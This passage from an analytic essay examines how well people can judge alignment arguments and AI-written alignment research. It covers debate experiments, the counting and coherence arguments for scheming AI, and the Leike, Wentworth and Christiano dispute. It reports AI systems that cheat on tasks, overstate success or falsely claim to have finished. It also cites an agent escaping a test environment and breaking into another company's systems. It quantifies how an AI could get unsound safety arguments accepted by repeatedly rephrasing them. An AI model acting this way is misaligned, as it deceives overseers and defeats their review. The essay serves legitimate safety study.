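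That assumption is hard to check. Elasky and his co-authors recommend that, before using a critic, people test whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They could measure this because hidden tests showed whether each program worked. They hypothesize that critics would also help with work that is harder to check, such as experimental design, but they have not tested this.

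A good record on checkable questions may make judges easier to mislead. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen the adviser get four questions right accepted its false answer to the fifth 67% of the time, more often than any other group. An AI system that was reliable on mathematics and programming could gain similar trust, and its readers would have no feedback to correct them when it argued about its own safety.

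In the usual design, one of the two answers is also guaranteed to be right, so a judge can succeed by rejecting the worse argument without establishing that the better one is sound. In a dispute about alignment, both sides could be wrong, or the question could rest on a confusion. Even the questions about science fiction stories sometimes had such problems. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate the official answers, and the debaters called 10% of them completely ambiguous and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. The researchers told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so on ambiguous questions judges were partly guessing what the writer had in mind, which they couldn't do on alignment questions because those have no official answers.

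Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how often judges agree and how confident they are, but neither is a substitute for accuracy. The AI panels often moved towards the majority view whether or not it was correct. Confidence was a somewhat better guide in Carro's study, where people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But the researchers could learn this only by checking the answers, and the relationship might not hold for harder questions.

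According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or a similar method of supervision in production, so experience from real use cannot yet fill the gap.

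## How experts have judged two existing alignment arguments

Alignment researchers have been judging each other's conceptual arguments for years without known correct answers to check against. Two of these arguments have a long enough public record to show who found a flaw, how long it took and whether the people who made the argument accepted the correction. Most of the record is blog posts and their comments, so it shows what particular people thought, not how opinion is divided across the field.

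### The counting argument

A scheming AI system is one that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined an argument that training is likely to produce such systems, which Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger had made in 2020 and 2022. In simplified form:

1. A system that isn't scheming does well in training only if it has a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers are rewarding.
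2. A scheming system can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training may help it gain the power to pursue that goal later.
3. So, among the possible systems that do well in training, far more are schemers than not.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

For example, if developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, a system that isn't scheming must want gold coins, or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want paperclips or staples and collect the coins only to keep its developers happy.

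Carlsmith himself raised the main objection to step 4, which is that training isn't random. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the set of candidates. Then 100 extra steps would be enough to offset the greater number of scheming goals, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith made up the ratio, but the example shows that even an enormous one may not matter much.

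He therefore relies on a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument and describes as "unprincipled and informal". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so people should take scheming seriously unless there is a good reason to think training avoids them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. He also worried that he might find scheming plausible partly because the people around him did.

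### An argument of the same form with a false conclusion

Three months later, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same reasoning to overfitting and reached a conclusion known to be false. A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network that generalises must answer new examples correctly, while one that overfits can give any answers, so there are far more ways to overfit. By the logic of the counting argument, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

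Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The number of assignments that get all 992 training problems right is only about 4,000 digits shorter. Nearly all of those assignments get most other sums wrong, but real networks trained on the problems learned to add.

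Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some networks that overfit this badly. The networks were almost perfect on their training data and barely better than chance on new data. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. Belrose and Pope concluded that nobody can predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities of each kind. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less. This isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because he assumed a system that already had goals and understood its training.

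Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but kept the hazy argument. His report had compared training to a man called Bob choosing a restaurant. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and 100 Mexican ones, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. In his reply, Carlsmith added that Bob had gone golfing the week before, although the town had many more cinemas than golf courses. The golf trip shows that counting can mislead, but it is no reason to be confident that Bob avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, training avoids overfitting, but that doesn't show that it avoids schemers. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count.

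Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete sets of answers, when they should have counted settings of a network's parameters. Training selects among these settings, and many of them can produce the same function. If the parameters hold *n* bits of information and a function needs only *k* of them, the other bits can take any value, so roughly 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings produce that function. The rule for addition needs far fewer bits than an arbitrary table of sums, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But Hubinger also wrote that researchers don't understand the parameters of real networks well enough to do this count for scheming.

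The objection thus refuted a version of the argument that neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger defends, and the dispute moved to what training favours. People still use the general idea. According to a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the question of why an AI would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue, and the answer begins, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the general form with the proviso that the larger class is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one. Critics and defenders still disagree about whether such a reason exists.

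### The coherence argument

The other argument concerns expected utility, which is the average of how good an action's possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system without exploitable weaknesses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, and Yudkowsky later popularised the idea.

His usual illustration is someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. She now has what she started with and is three cents poorer. She has followed a dominated strategy, one that leaves her worse off by her own standards than another she could have followed. The argument runs:

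1. Mathematical theorems show that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they were maximising expected utility.
4. So they will pursue goals, and will tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to step 4 in 2018, eleven years after Omohundro's paper. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. To construct one, let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the system's next action, and define

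*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximises this function, although it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. We therefore can't infer anything from step 3 about what a system will do unless we also know what kind of utility function it has.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that others had noticed this before. Shah later found nearly all of the technical content in an older paper on decision theory. So the correction had been available outside the field, but people who used the argument either did not know of it or did not see that it applied.

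Most of those who replied accepted the mathematics. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), judged Shah broadly correct, though he thought the issue was more complex. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the objection "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The 2021 AI Impacts article argues that coherence still pushes systems towards pursuing goals, even if it doesn't logically require them to. A later AI Impacts summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, states as fact that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

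### Whether the theorems exist

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people had cited for step 1 proves what the step requires. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Roughly, the axioms are that the agent can compare any two options, its preferences don't run in circles, mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is better, and no option is infinitely better than another. The theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies.

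Thornley focused on the first axiom, completeness. Suppose a woman has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 a year for the Lisbon job would make her prefer it. For many people it wouldn't, because the two lives are too different to compare so finely. If that is true of her, her preferences are incomplete, and nobody can represent her as maximising expected utility.

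She can avoid being exploited through her incomplete preferences by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Without this rule, she could give up the better-paid Lisbon offer for Oslo, then give up Oslo for the original Lisbon offer, and end up €100 a year worse off. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the original Lisbon offer to Oslo. An AI system could follow the same rule.

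Shah and Thornley soon agreed on a correct version of the claim: an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. They still disagreed about whether others had made a real mistake. Thornley thought an error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Shah thought that people summarising a theorem in English often leave out conditions, and said he had made much the same criticism in 2018.

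The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had published a book on exploitation arguments the year before, disputed the rule. Once the woman has chosen Oslo, she can no longer have the better Lisbon offer, and he sees no reason for her to refuse the lower one because of it. Thornley replied that Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, while his own question was how advanced AI systems will behave. A system might follow the rule whether or not it is rational to do so.

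In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection had missed the original argument. He accepted that a system could in theory want to trade in circles forever, but thought that almost any training that rewards later outcomes would eliminate such preferences. As an example of what training produces instead, he cited an incident in which an agent escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems while trying to do well on a benchmark (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

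This defence relies on a claim about training that is not part of any coherence theorem. One reply to Yudkowsky therefore divided the argument into two claims that both need to be shown: an AI system will care about outcomes, and a very capable system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. The person who wrote the reply strongly expected both to be true, but thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first without arguing for it.

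### How far the two arguments were demonstrable

A person with the right answer to a logic puzzle can usually persuade a group if the conditions Laughlin and Ellis described are met. These two disputes met some of those conditions for questions about what follows from a theorem or a count, but few for questions about real training.

Experts had an agreed way to check the mathematics, so Shah and Thornley could settle what a theorem says by reading its assumptions, but there was no agreed way to decide what counts as pursuing a goal. Ngo supported Shah's conclusion but later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he had used to analyse it. In the dispute over scheming, both sides accepted the rules of probability but disagreed about whether to count goals, functions or parameter settings. Carlsmith acknowledged that the space of possible goals isn't well defined.

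They also had enough information to settle the mathematical questions. The theorems had been in print for decades, and researchers knew well before 2023 that large networks usually generalise. But they lacked information about how training shapes systems much more capable than any they could study. In one experiment discussed under Belrose and Pope's essay, a system trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem. A critic of counting arguments took this as a sign that training doesn't pick goals at random from a vast space. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the system was far too simple to scheme, so it provides little evidence about systems that could.

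Evidence about coherence has a similar limitation. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* compares animals, people, organisations and machine learning models, and suggests that smarter entities tend to be less coherent. This finding counts somewhat against the coherence argument, but it relies on people's judgements of intelligence and coherence, and may not hold for AI systems that developers train to achieve long-term results.

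The people who had made the arguments could recognise the mathematical corrections. Shah's construction takes one line, and even a reviewer who thought it missed Yudkowsky's point agreed that it was true. But about a year later, Shah wrote that the community still didn't seem to believe it. Evidently, people find it easier to accept a correction than to give up the conclusions they drew from the mistake.

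The arguments were harder to judge in the dispute over counting. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay gave its central point a very grudging +9, then lowered this to +1 after reading a comment by Byrnes. Byrnes had argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to vary. A program that leaves its goal to chance could therefore be simpler than one that specifies a helpful goal. The reviewer still couldn't see what the counting added to the argument, asked for help, and was careful to write "I don't get it" rather than "This is wrong". The reviewer was well informed and willing to change position, but couldn't tell whether the argument was flawed or they had failed to understand it.

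Critics had the motivation and time to demonstrate the errors, and they did so clearly with the overfitting example and the twitching robot. Presentation sometimes caused confusion. Several readers of Thornley's essay objected to his claim that there are no coherence theorems, because the theorems he discussed exist and concern something people call coherence. One suggested that a different title would have avoided the confusion.

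Demonstrations like these can show that an inference fails, but not that its conclusion is false. Critics also cannot demonstrate a flaw in a step that nobody has stated. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they say neither lays out its premises clearly nor offers a theory that data could refute.

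### Reading the record

Mercier and Sperber expect people to find flaws mainly in arguments they disagree with. Belrose and Pope fit this pattern, but Carlsmith and Shah found fault with arguments even though they accepted much of the conclusion. Carlsmith published the main objection to the counting argument alongside the argument itself, and Shah criticised the coherence argument although he too worries about AI systems that pursue goals. These two may be unusual, or people who expect expert readers may learn to look for objections in advance, as senior scientists in the laboratories Dunbar studied seemed to.

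Popularity would have been a poor guide to which side was right. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists the main posts. Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the argument and Thornley's denial that the theorems exist both have a score of 158 there. Readers may vote for a post because it is interesting or well written, so the scores don't measure how many people each post convinced.

Two arguments cannot give an error rate either. Their record is detailed because critics attacked them prominently. If researchers had accepted an unsound argument and nobody had ever noticed, or had all accepted a sound one at once, there would be no dispute to study. The delays are also hard to interpret, because few people were working on alignment for much of the sixteen years between Omohundro's paper and Thornley's essay.

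Experts can keep disagreeing even when none of them has judged the arguments badly. On Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian approach, people who agree about the strength of the evidence can still reach very different conclusions if they started with very different probabilities. For example, evidence that is ten times more likely if advanced systems will scheme than if they won't would raise the probability of scheming from 25% to about 77%, but from 0.1% to only about 1%.

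## The dispute over human judgement of AI-written alignment research

Readers of the counting and coherence arguments could assume that the authors believed them. If AI systems take over much of alignment research, reviewers will have far more to read, and much of it may come from systems that developers trained to win reviewers' approval. Researchers disagree about whether human judgement would still be good enough.

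### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers build an AI system that could make more progress on alignment than they can, instead of continuing to look for a complete solution. He called this system a minimal viable product. It would produce most of the research, and people would evaluate the results.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defends this plan by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Football fans can see who is winning even if they can't play well. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and an employer can judge a year's work in much less than a year. He also gives exceptions, such as nutritional supplements, many of which are poor because customers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them.

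His closest comparison to alignment research is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because such conferences reject most papers. If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that a paper accepted by one committee has only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. Leike notes that agreement about accepting the highest-rated papers was much higher, at 94%. But two committees that agree could both be wrong.

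Leike doesn't think his examples prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He adds that if it weren't, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it alone. This is a good reason to want evaluation to work, but it isn't evidence that it does. One commenter on his proposal instead expected people to accept an alignment proposal too easily, because informal arguments often look good despite hidden flaws.

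Two of Leike's own caveats bear on conceptual arguments. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers that its training uses, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. Evaluation may also lose much of its advantage without feedback from the real world. If a reviewer can't run a program because they suspect it is dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. Nobody can run a conceptual argument either, and Leike wrote in the same essay that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress.

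### Wentworth and Christiano

When Leike's proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that it ignored the main problem. If developers train a system to produce strategies that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward strategies that fool the reviewer. This selection pressure arises whenever people use a judge's approval to choose outputs or train a system.

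Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before Leike's proposal, replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. He thought people recognize good work far more easily than they produce it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but only slightly more easily in some fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. He placed alignment between the two, and said some kinds of alignment work are much easier to evaluate than others.

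Wentworth thought the fields differ because mathematics and physics have precise definitions that hold up under pressure, whereas alignment researchers have no such definition of, say, a system's goals. Christiano did not accept this explanation. He thought that even in mathematics and physics, people can recognize such a definition much more easily than they can invent one.

Wentworth also expected that, of all the ten-page proposals that would convince a reviewer, only a tiny fraction would be correct, because correctness is a complicated extra requirement. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up figures. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising proposal chosen at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. More review time would reduce the number that look promising, but perhaps not by enough.

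Christiano pointed out that the same counting argument applies to human authors, and he thought it only partly true that most of their persuasive proposals would be bad. The argument also has the weakness that Belrose and Pope found in the argument about scheming, because an author does not choose at random among all the texts that would convince a reader. Wentworth answered Christiano that people can observe their own thinking as they write, so they have more evidence than the finished text. He suspected that an AI system would think so differently from us that faking a human-readable line of thought would be easier for it than following one.

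Christiano and Wentworth agreed on what divided them. As Christiano summarised it, Wentworth held that evaluation is no easier than generation unless the evaluator is nearly perfect. Christiano thought this was obviously wrong. He accepted that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but he thought that doing good work soon becomes easier in a long review with well-informed critics.

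Leike joined the discussion and distinguished two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people on their own can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was unlikely to be true. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was fairly optimistic about this one.

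Two years later, Wentworth gave everyday examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. A desk may hold the screen at an angle that hurts his neck hours later, and he may take a long time to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects AI-written alignment research to have such flaws too, because people don't know what to look for.

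One reply objected that Wentworth was arguing that verification is hard, while the claim in dispute was that it is easier than generation. A refrigerator with hidden faults is still a good purchase for someone who could not have built a better one. Wentworth answered that, for AI risk, we can't delegate if our survival depends on even one property that we can't easily verify. This seems right for a safety argument that people will act on only once, since a reviewer might find it ten times easier to evaluate than to write and still miss a critical flaw. For research that others will test and build on, comparing evaluation with doing the work oneself is more useful.

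Christiano has since described the problem in terms closer to Wentworth's, although he didn't mention their exchange. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview from the same month, in which he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models but gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves, but people would then have to decide whether to believe them.

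### Rejecting bad papers and ranking good ones

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with Leike at OpenAI, wrote that it takes him months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. The AI safety researcher Aaron Scher disagreed. He suspected that people who say this are remembering times when they correctly recognized a bad paper. To direct research, they would also have to tell an acceptable paper from a good or a great one.

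Scher pointed out that psychologists built on unreliable findings for years before anyone noticed. In AI, after a year and dozens of papers comparing two methods of training models on human preferences, researchers who published their work still hadn't settled which was better. He accepted that evaluating alignment research is probably at least a little easier than doing it, but doubted that the difference is large enough for a plan to rely on. He added that mistakes might not matter much if many AI systems explore many directions at once, because some of them can follow up a promising result and find out that it was wrong.

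In *TASTE*, a later study at Anthropic, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to the ability that Scher doubted. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. To estimate agreement, Baig, Joren and Benton compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so that discussion partners could not raise the figure by giving in to each other.

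| Preferences between two proposals | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| As above, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. The rise to 68% after discussion fits the argumentative theory's claim that discussion improves evaluation, but the later figure also excludes the less confident preferences, so discussion may explain only part of the rise. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

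These results support Scher, with some reservations. One model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been close in quality, and people who are bad at ranking similar proposals can still be good at spotting a fatal flaw. The proposals were also for experiments, which people can eventually run. Researchers could well agree less about conceptual arguments, and they can agree and still be wrong about either kind of work. AI systems are not yet better judges. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5, matched the researchers' final preferences 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

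### Starting with research that experiments can check

Because people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual work, Carlsmith proposes in his 2025 essay that AI systems first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment. Developers would then use a very large amount of this research to improve how they evaluate the rest.

Some of the experiments would test ways of helping people judge a piece of work, such as debate. Others would examine the system that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it and how. Similarly, if researchers understood why a system is honest on questions they can check, they might be able to predict whether it will be honest on questions they can't. They could also study the system's internal workings for signs that it was trying to mislead them. Carlsmith calls this process-focused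 evaluation, and he thinks it matters more as people become less able to judge the work itself.

Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments on methods such as debate are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where there are no agreed answers to compare the verdicts with. He doubts that a huge team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. Human experts might have the same difficulty with superhuman research. A scheming system could also tamper with the evidence about itself. But he thinks research at the level of the best human experts should be much easier to evaluate.

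A critic who commented on the essay argued that ordinary science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their signalling chemicals and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the two experiments would only confirm both numbers, so somebody has to consider that one experiment may have measured something else.

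Carlsmith replied that this still counts as research people can check, because an experiment can test that explanation once somebody has proposed it. The critic answered that a researcher can ask an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea and usually check any idea it names. If the system answers that nothing is missing, the researcher has nothing to check. Carlsmith's plan therefore seems better suited to finding new ideas than to showing that a safety argument has left nothing out.

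In the same discussion, another reader argued that research to make AI more capable might be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can measure capability by revenue, for example, and can try again after a failure. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible. He thinks it is one reason limits on the pace of AI development matter even if people can automate alignment research safely.

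### Convincing mistakes without deceptive systems

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. It argues that even if the AIs doing alignment research are not secretly sabotaging it, their work could lead people to a convincing but badly wrong estimate of whether the next system is safe.

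The danger comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a system's behaviour in use. If developers train an AI system on people's verdicts about such questions, it learns to make the mistakes that people don't catch. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers wouldn't look for them. For instance, an AI system doing safety research might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was being tested for scheming.

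In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Physicists gave up the idea after experiments failed to detect the aether and Einstein proposed a theory that didn't need it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the event that reveals the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

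Combining many results is another fuzzy task. Suppose people think a system is as likely to be scheming as not, and it then passes ten tests. Suppose also that a safe system always passes, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability that this system is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

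Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption about how such systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and a scheming system would then pass every test, the probability that a system is scheming after it passes all ten is about 9%. Each test report could be accurate, so checking them one by one would reveal no error. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI-written research, because copies of one model share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes.

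Jacob Pfau, one of the institute's authors, had already raised this point in a comment on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that having one model do most of the research would remove that protection. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, agreed that this was a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He also thought that most of the small judgements in a research project don't matter much.

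Leike is more optimistic about alignment in general in this essay than in his 2022 one, but he reports little progress on this part of it. He writes that his team spent much of 2025 on fuzzy tasks without getting far, and that he doesn't really know why. He thinks automated research can advance anyway, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. In a later post on X, however, he wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

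### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about which concepts the research will need. Leike expects people to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because it will be in their own field, and he would leave superintelligence to that researcher and its successors. Bowkis and colleagues are thinking of the later stage, when a solution may depend on ideas that no human has. Both could be right, in which case people could judge the early research but would eventually have to rely on AI systems they had approved earlier, and any mistake in the early judgements would carry forward. The dispute over Mochizuki's proof suggests that experts can fail to understand unfamiliar concepts even when they have years to study them.

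Wentworth's objection applies most directly if developers reward a system for persuading reviewers. One commenter on Leike's proposal suggested training the system to imitate existing alignment research instead, so that it would not be rewarded for fooling anyone. The system would still copy human mistakes, but training would not select for mistakes that reviewers miss. However, imitation may not make a system much more capable than the people it imitates, and developers already train models by rewarding results.

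Some current systems behave as Wentworth would expect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models often oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Reviewers can catch many such errors now, but the same kind of pressure that causes them could later produce errors that reviewers can't catch.

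Christiano's answer to Wentworth and Leike's weaker claim both depend on a critic as able as the author, which could make the research easier for people to judge. In an early experiment that encouraged Leike, people found 50% more flaws with the help of a model's criticisms than they found alone. Later debate experiments suggest that a critic helps most when it can point to something specific that the judge can test.

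Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for safety assessments. Debate is supposed to reduce a long argument to one small step that a person can judge correctly. But that step might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts would still disagree about that. Debate also has no good way of combining uncertain results that share an assumption. The institute's researchers leave open whether the smaller questions would be enough easier than the original one for the method to help. They suggest testing this with questions that only specialists can answer, or by having one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with AI help.

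### How repeated attempts weaken a judge

The number of attempts is the easiest of these factors to quantify. In the first experiment with disguised arguments, people judged each argument once. 41% of the arguments supported valid answers, and people accepted 59% of those and 34% of the arguments for invalid answers.

Suppose an AI system can argue for each conclusion several times, in different words, until a reader accepts it. If a reader accepts an argument with probability *a*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With five attempts, the system gets 99% of its valid conclusions accepted and 88% of its invalid ones. The table gives the results for other numbers of attempts, calculated from the experiment's original counts.

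| Attempts allowed | Valid conclusions accepted | Invalid conclusions accepted | Share of accepted conclusions that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 34% | 54% |
| 2 | 83% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 72% | 47% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 44% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 41% |

After five attempts, the accepted conclusions are hardly more likely to be valid than the ones the system started with. The readers are as strict and discriminating with each argument as before, but because the system can keep trying, they eventually accept almost all of its conclusions.

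The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, as if a new reader with the same abilities judged it. Real verdicts would be less independent, because a reader who has spotted a flaw may recognize it in new wording, and some arguments would convince nobody however often the system rephrased them. If every reader always gave the same verdict on the same conclusion, extra attempts would leave the share at 54%.

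Other assumptions make the effect look too small. The system in the example rewords its arguments blindly, whereas a trained one could learn which wordings readers accept. It also makes the same number of attempts for every conclusion. If it made one attempt for each valid conclusion and five for each invalid one, only 32% of what readers accepted would be valid, which is worse than having no readers.

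The result also depends on the attempts all supporting the same conclusion. If a system submitted a different conclusion each time, from the same mixture of valid and invalid ones, 54% of the accepted conclusions would be valid however many it submitted. Leike's claim that computing power makes up for a judge who rejects too much good work therefore holds when developers want any good idea from a large supply. But an argument that a particular system is safe has a fixed conclusion, and if the system is unsafe, every argument for its safety is unsound.

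A better judge can withstand more attempts, but not an unlimited number. If a judge accepts 90% of valid arguments and 5% of invalid ones, 93% of what she accepts is valid when the system gets one attempt for each conclusion. That share falls to 75% with five attempts and is back to 41% with a hundred. So Wentworth's claim that only a nearly perfect evaluator helps is roughly right for a system that can try hundreds of times, and Christiano's reply is right for one that can try only a few times.

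Reviewers could protect themselves by keeping a record of rejected attempts. In the original example, 54% of the conclusions that readers accept on the first attempt are valid, but only 15% of those they first accept on the fifth. Four earlier rejections would therefore give a reader a strong reason to distrust her own approval, but she wouldn't know about them if she saw only the fifth version.

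Developers could also penalise rejected arguments. Suppose a system gains one point when a reader accepts its argument and loses points when the reader rejects it. On average, it gains by submitting a valid argument if the penalty is less than about 1.4 points, and by submitting an invalid one only if the penalty is less than about 0.5. A one-point penalty would therefore discourage invalid arguments but not valid ones, if the system can tell them apart. A system that can't would score best by submitting everything if the penalty is below 0.8 points and nothing if it is above. Penalties could therefore deter a system from arguing for conclusions it can identify as false, but they would do little about the unintentional mistakes that worry the AI Security Institute.

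A critic that developers reward for finding real flaws could help with both. If the critic halved the acceptance rate for invalid arguments and left the rate for valid ones unchanged, 70% of accepted conclusions would be valid after one attempt. After five attempts, the share would fall to 53%, about what readers achieved alone after one. If the critic instead permanently ruled out half of the invalid conclusions, so that no rewording could bring them back, the share after five attempts would be 61%. A critic would help less if it found fewer flaws than the author could hide, or if it also talked readers out of valid conclusions.

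Selection doesn't always do harm this quickly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* is named after the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. In tasks such as summarising text, the researchers could train a model against an imperfect measure of quality for a long time before real quality began to fall. They would have had to pick the best of about 60,000 outputs to put the same pressure on the measure. The measure scored each output, so a good summary could beat a passable one, whereas the readers in the example only accept or reject. People are also fairly good at judging summaries, but the experiments with safety researchers suggest that they are much less reliable at judging alignment research.
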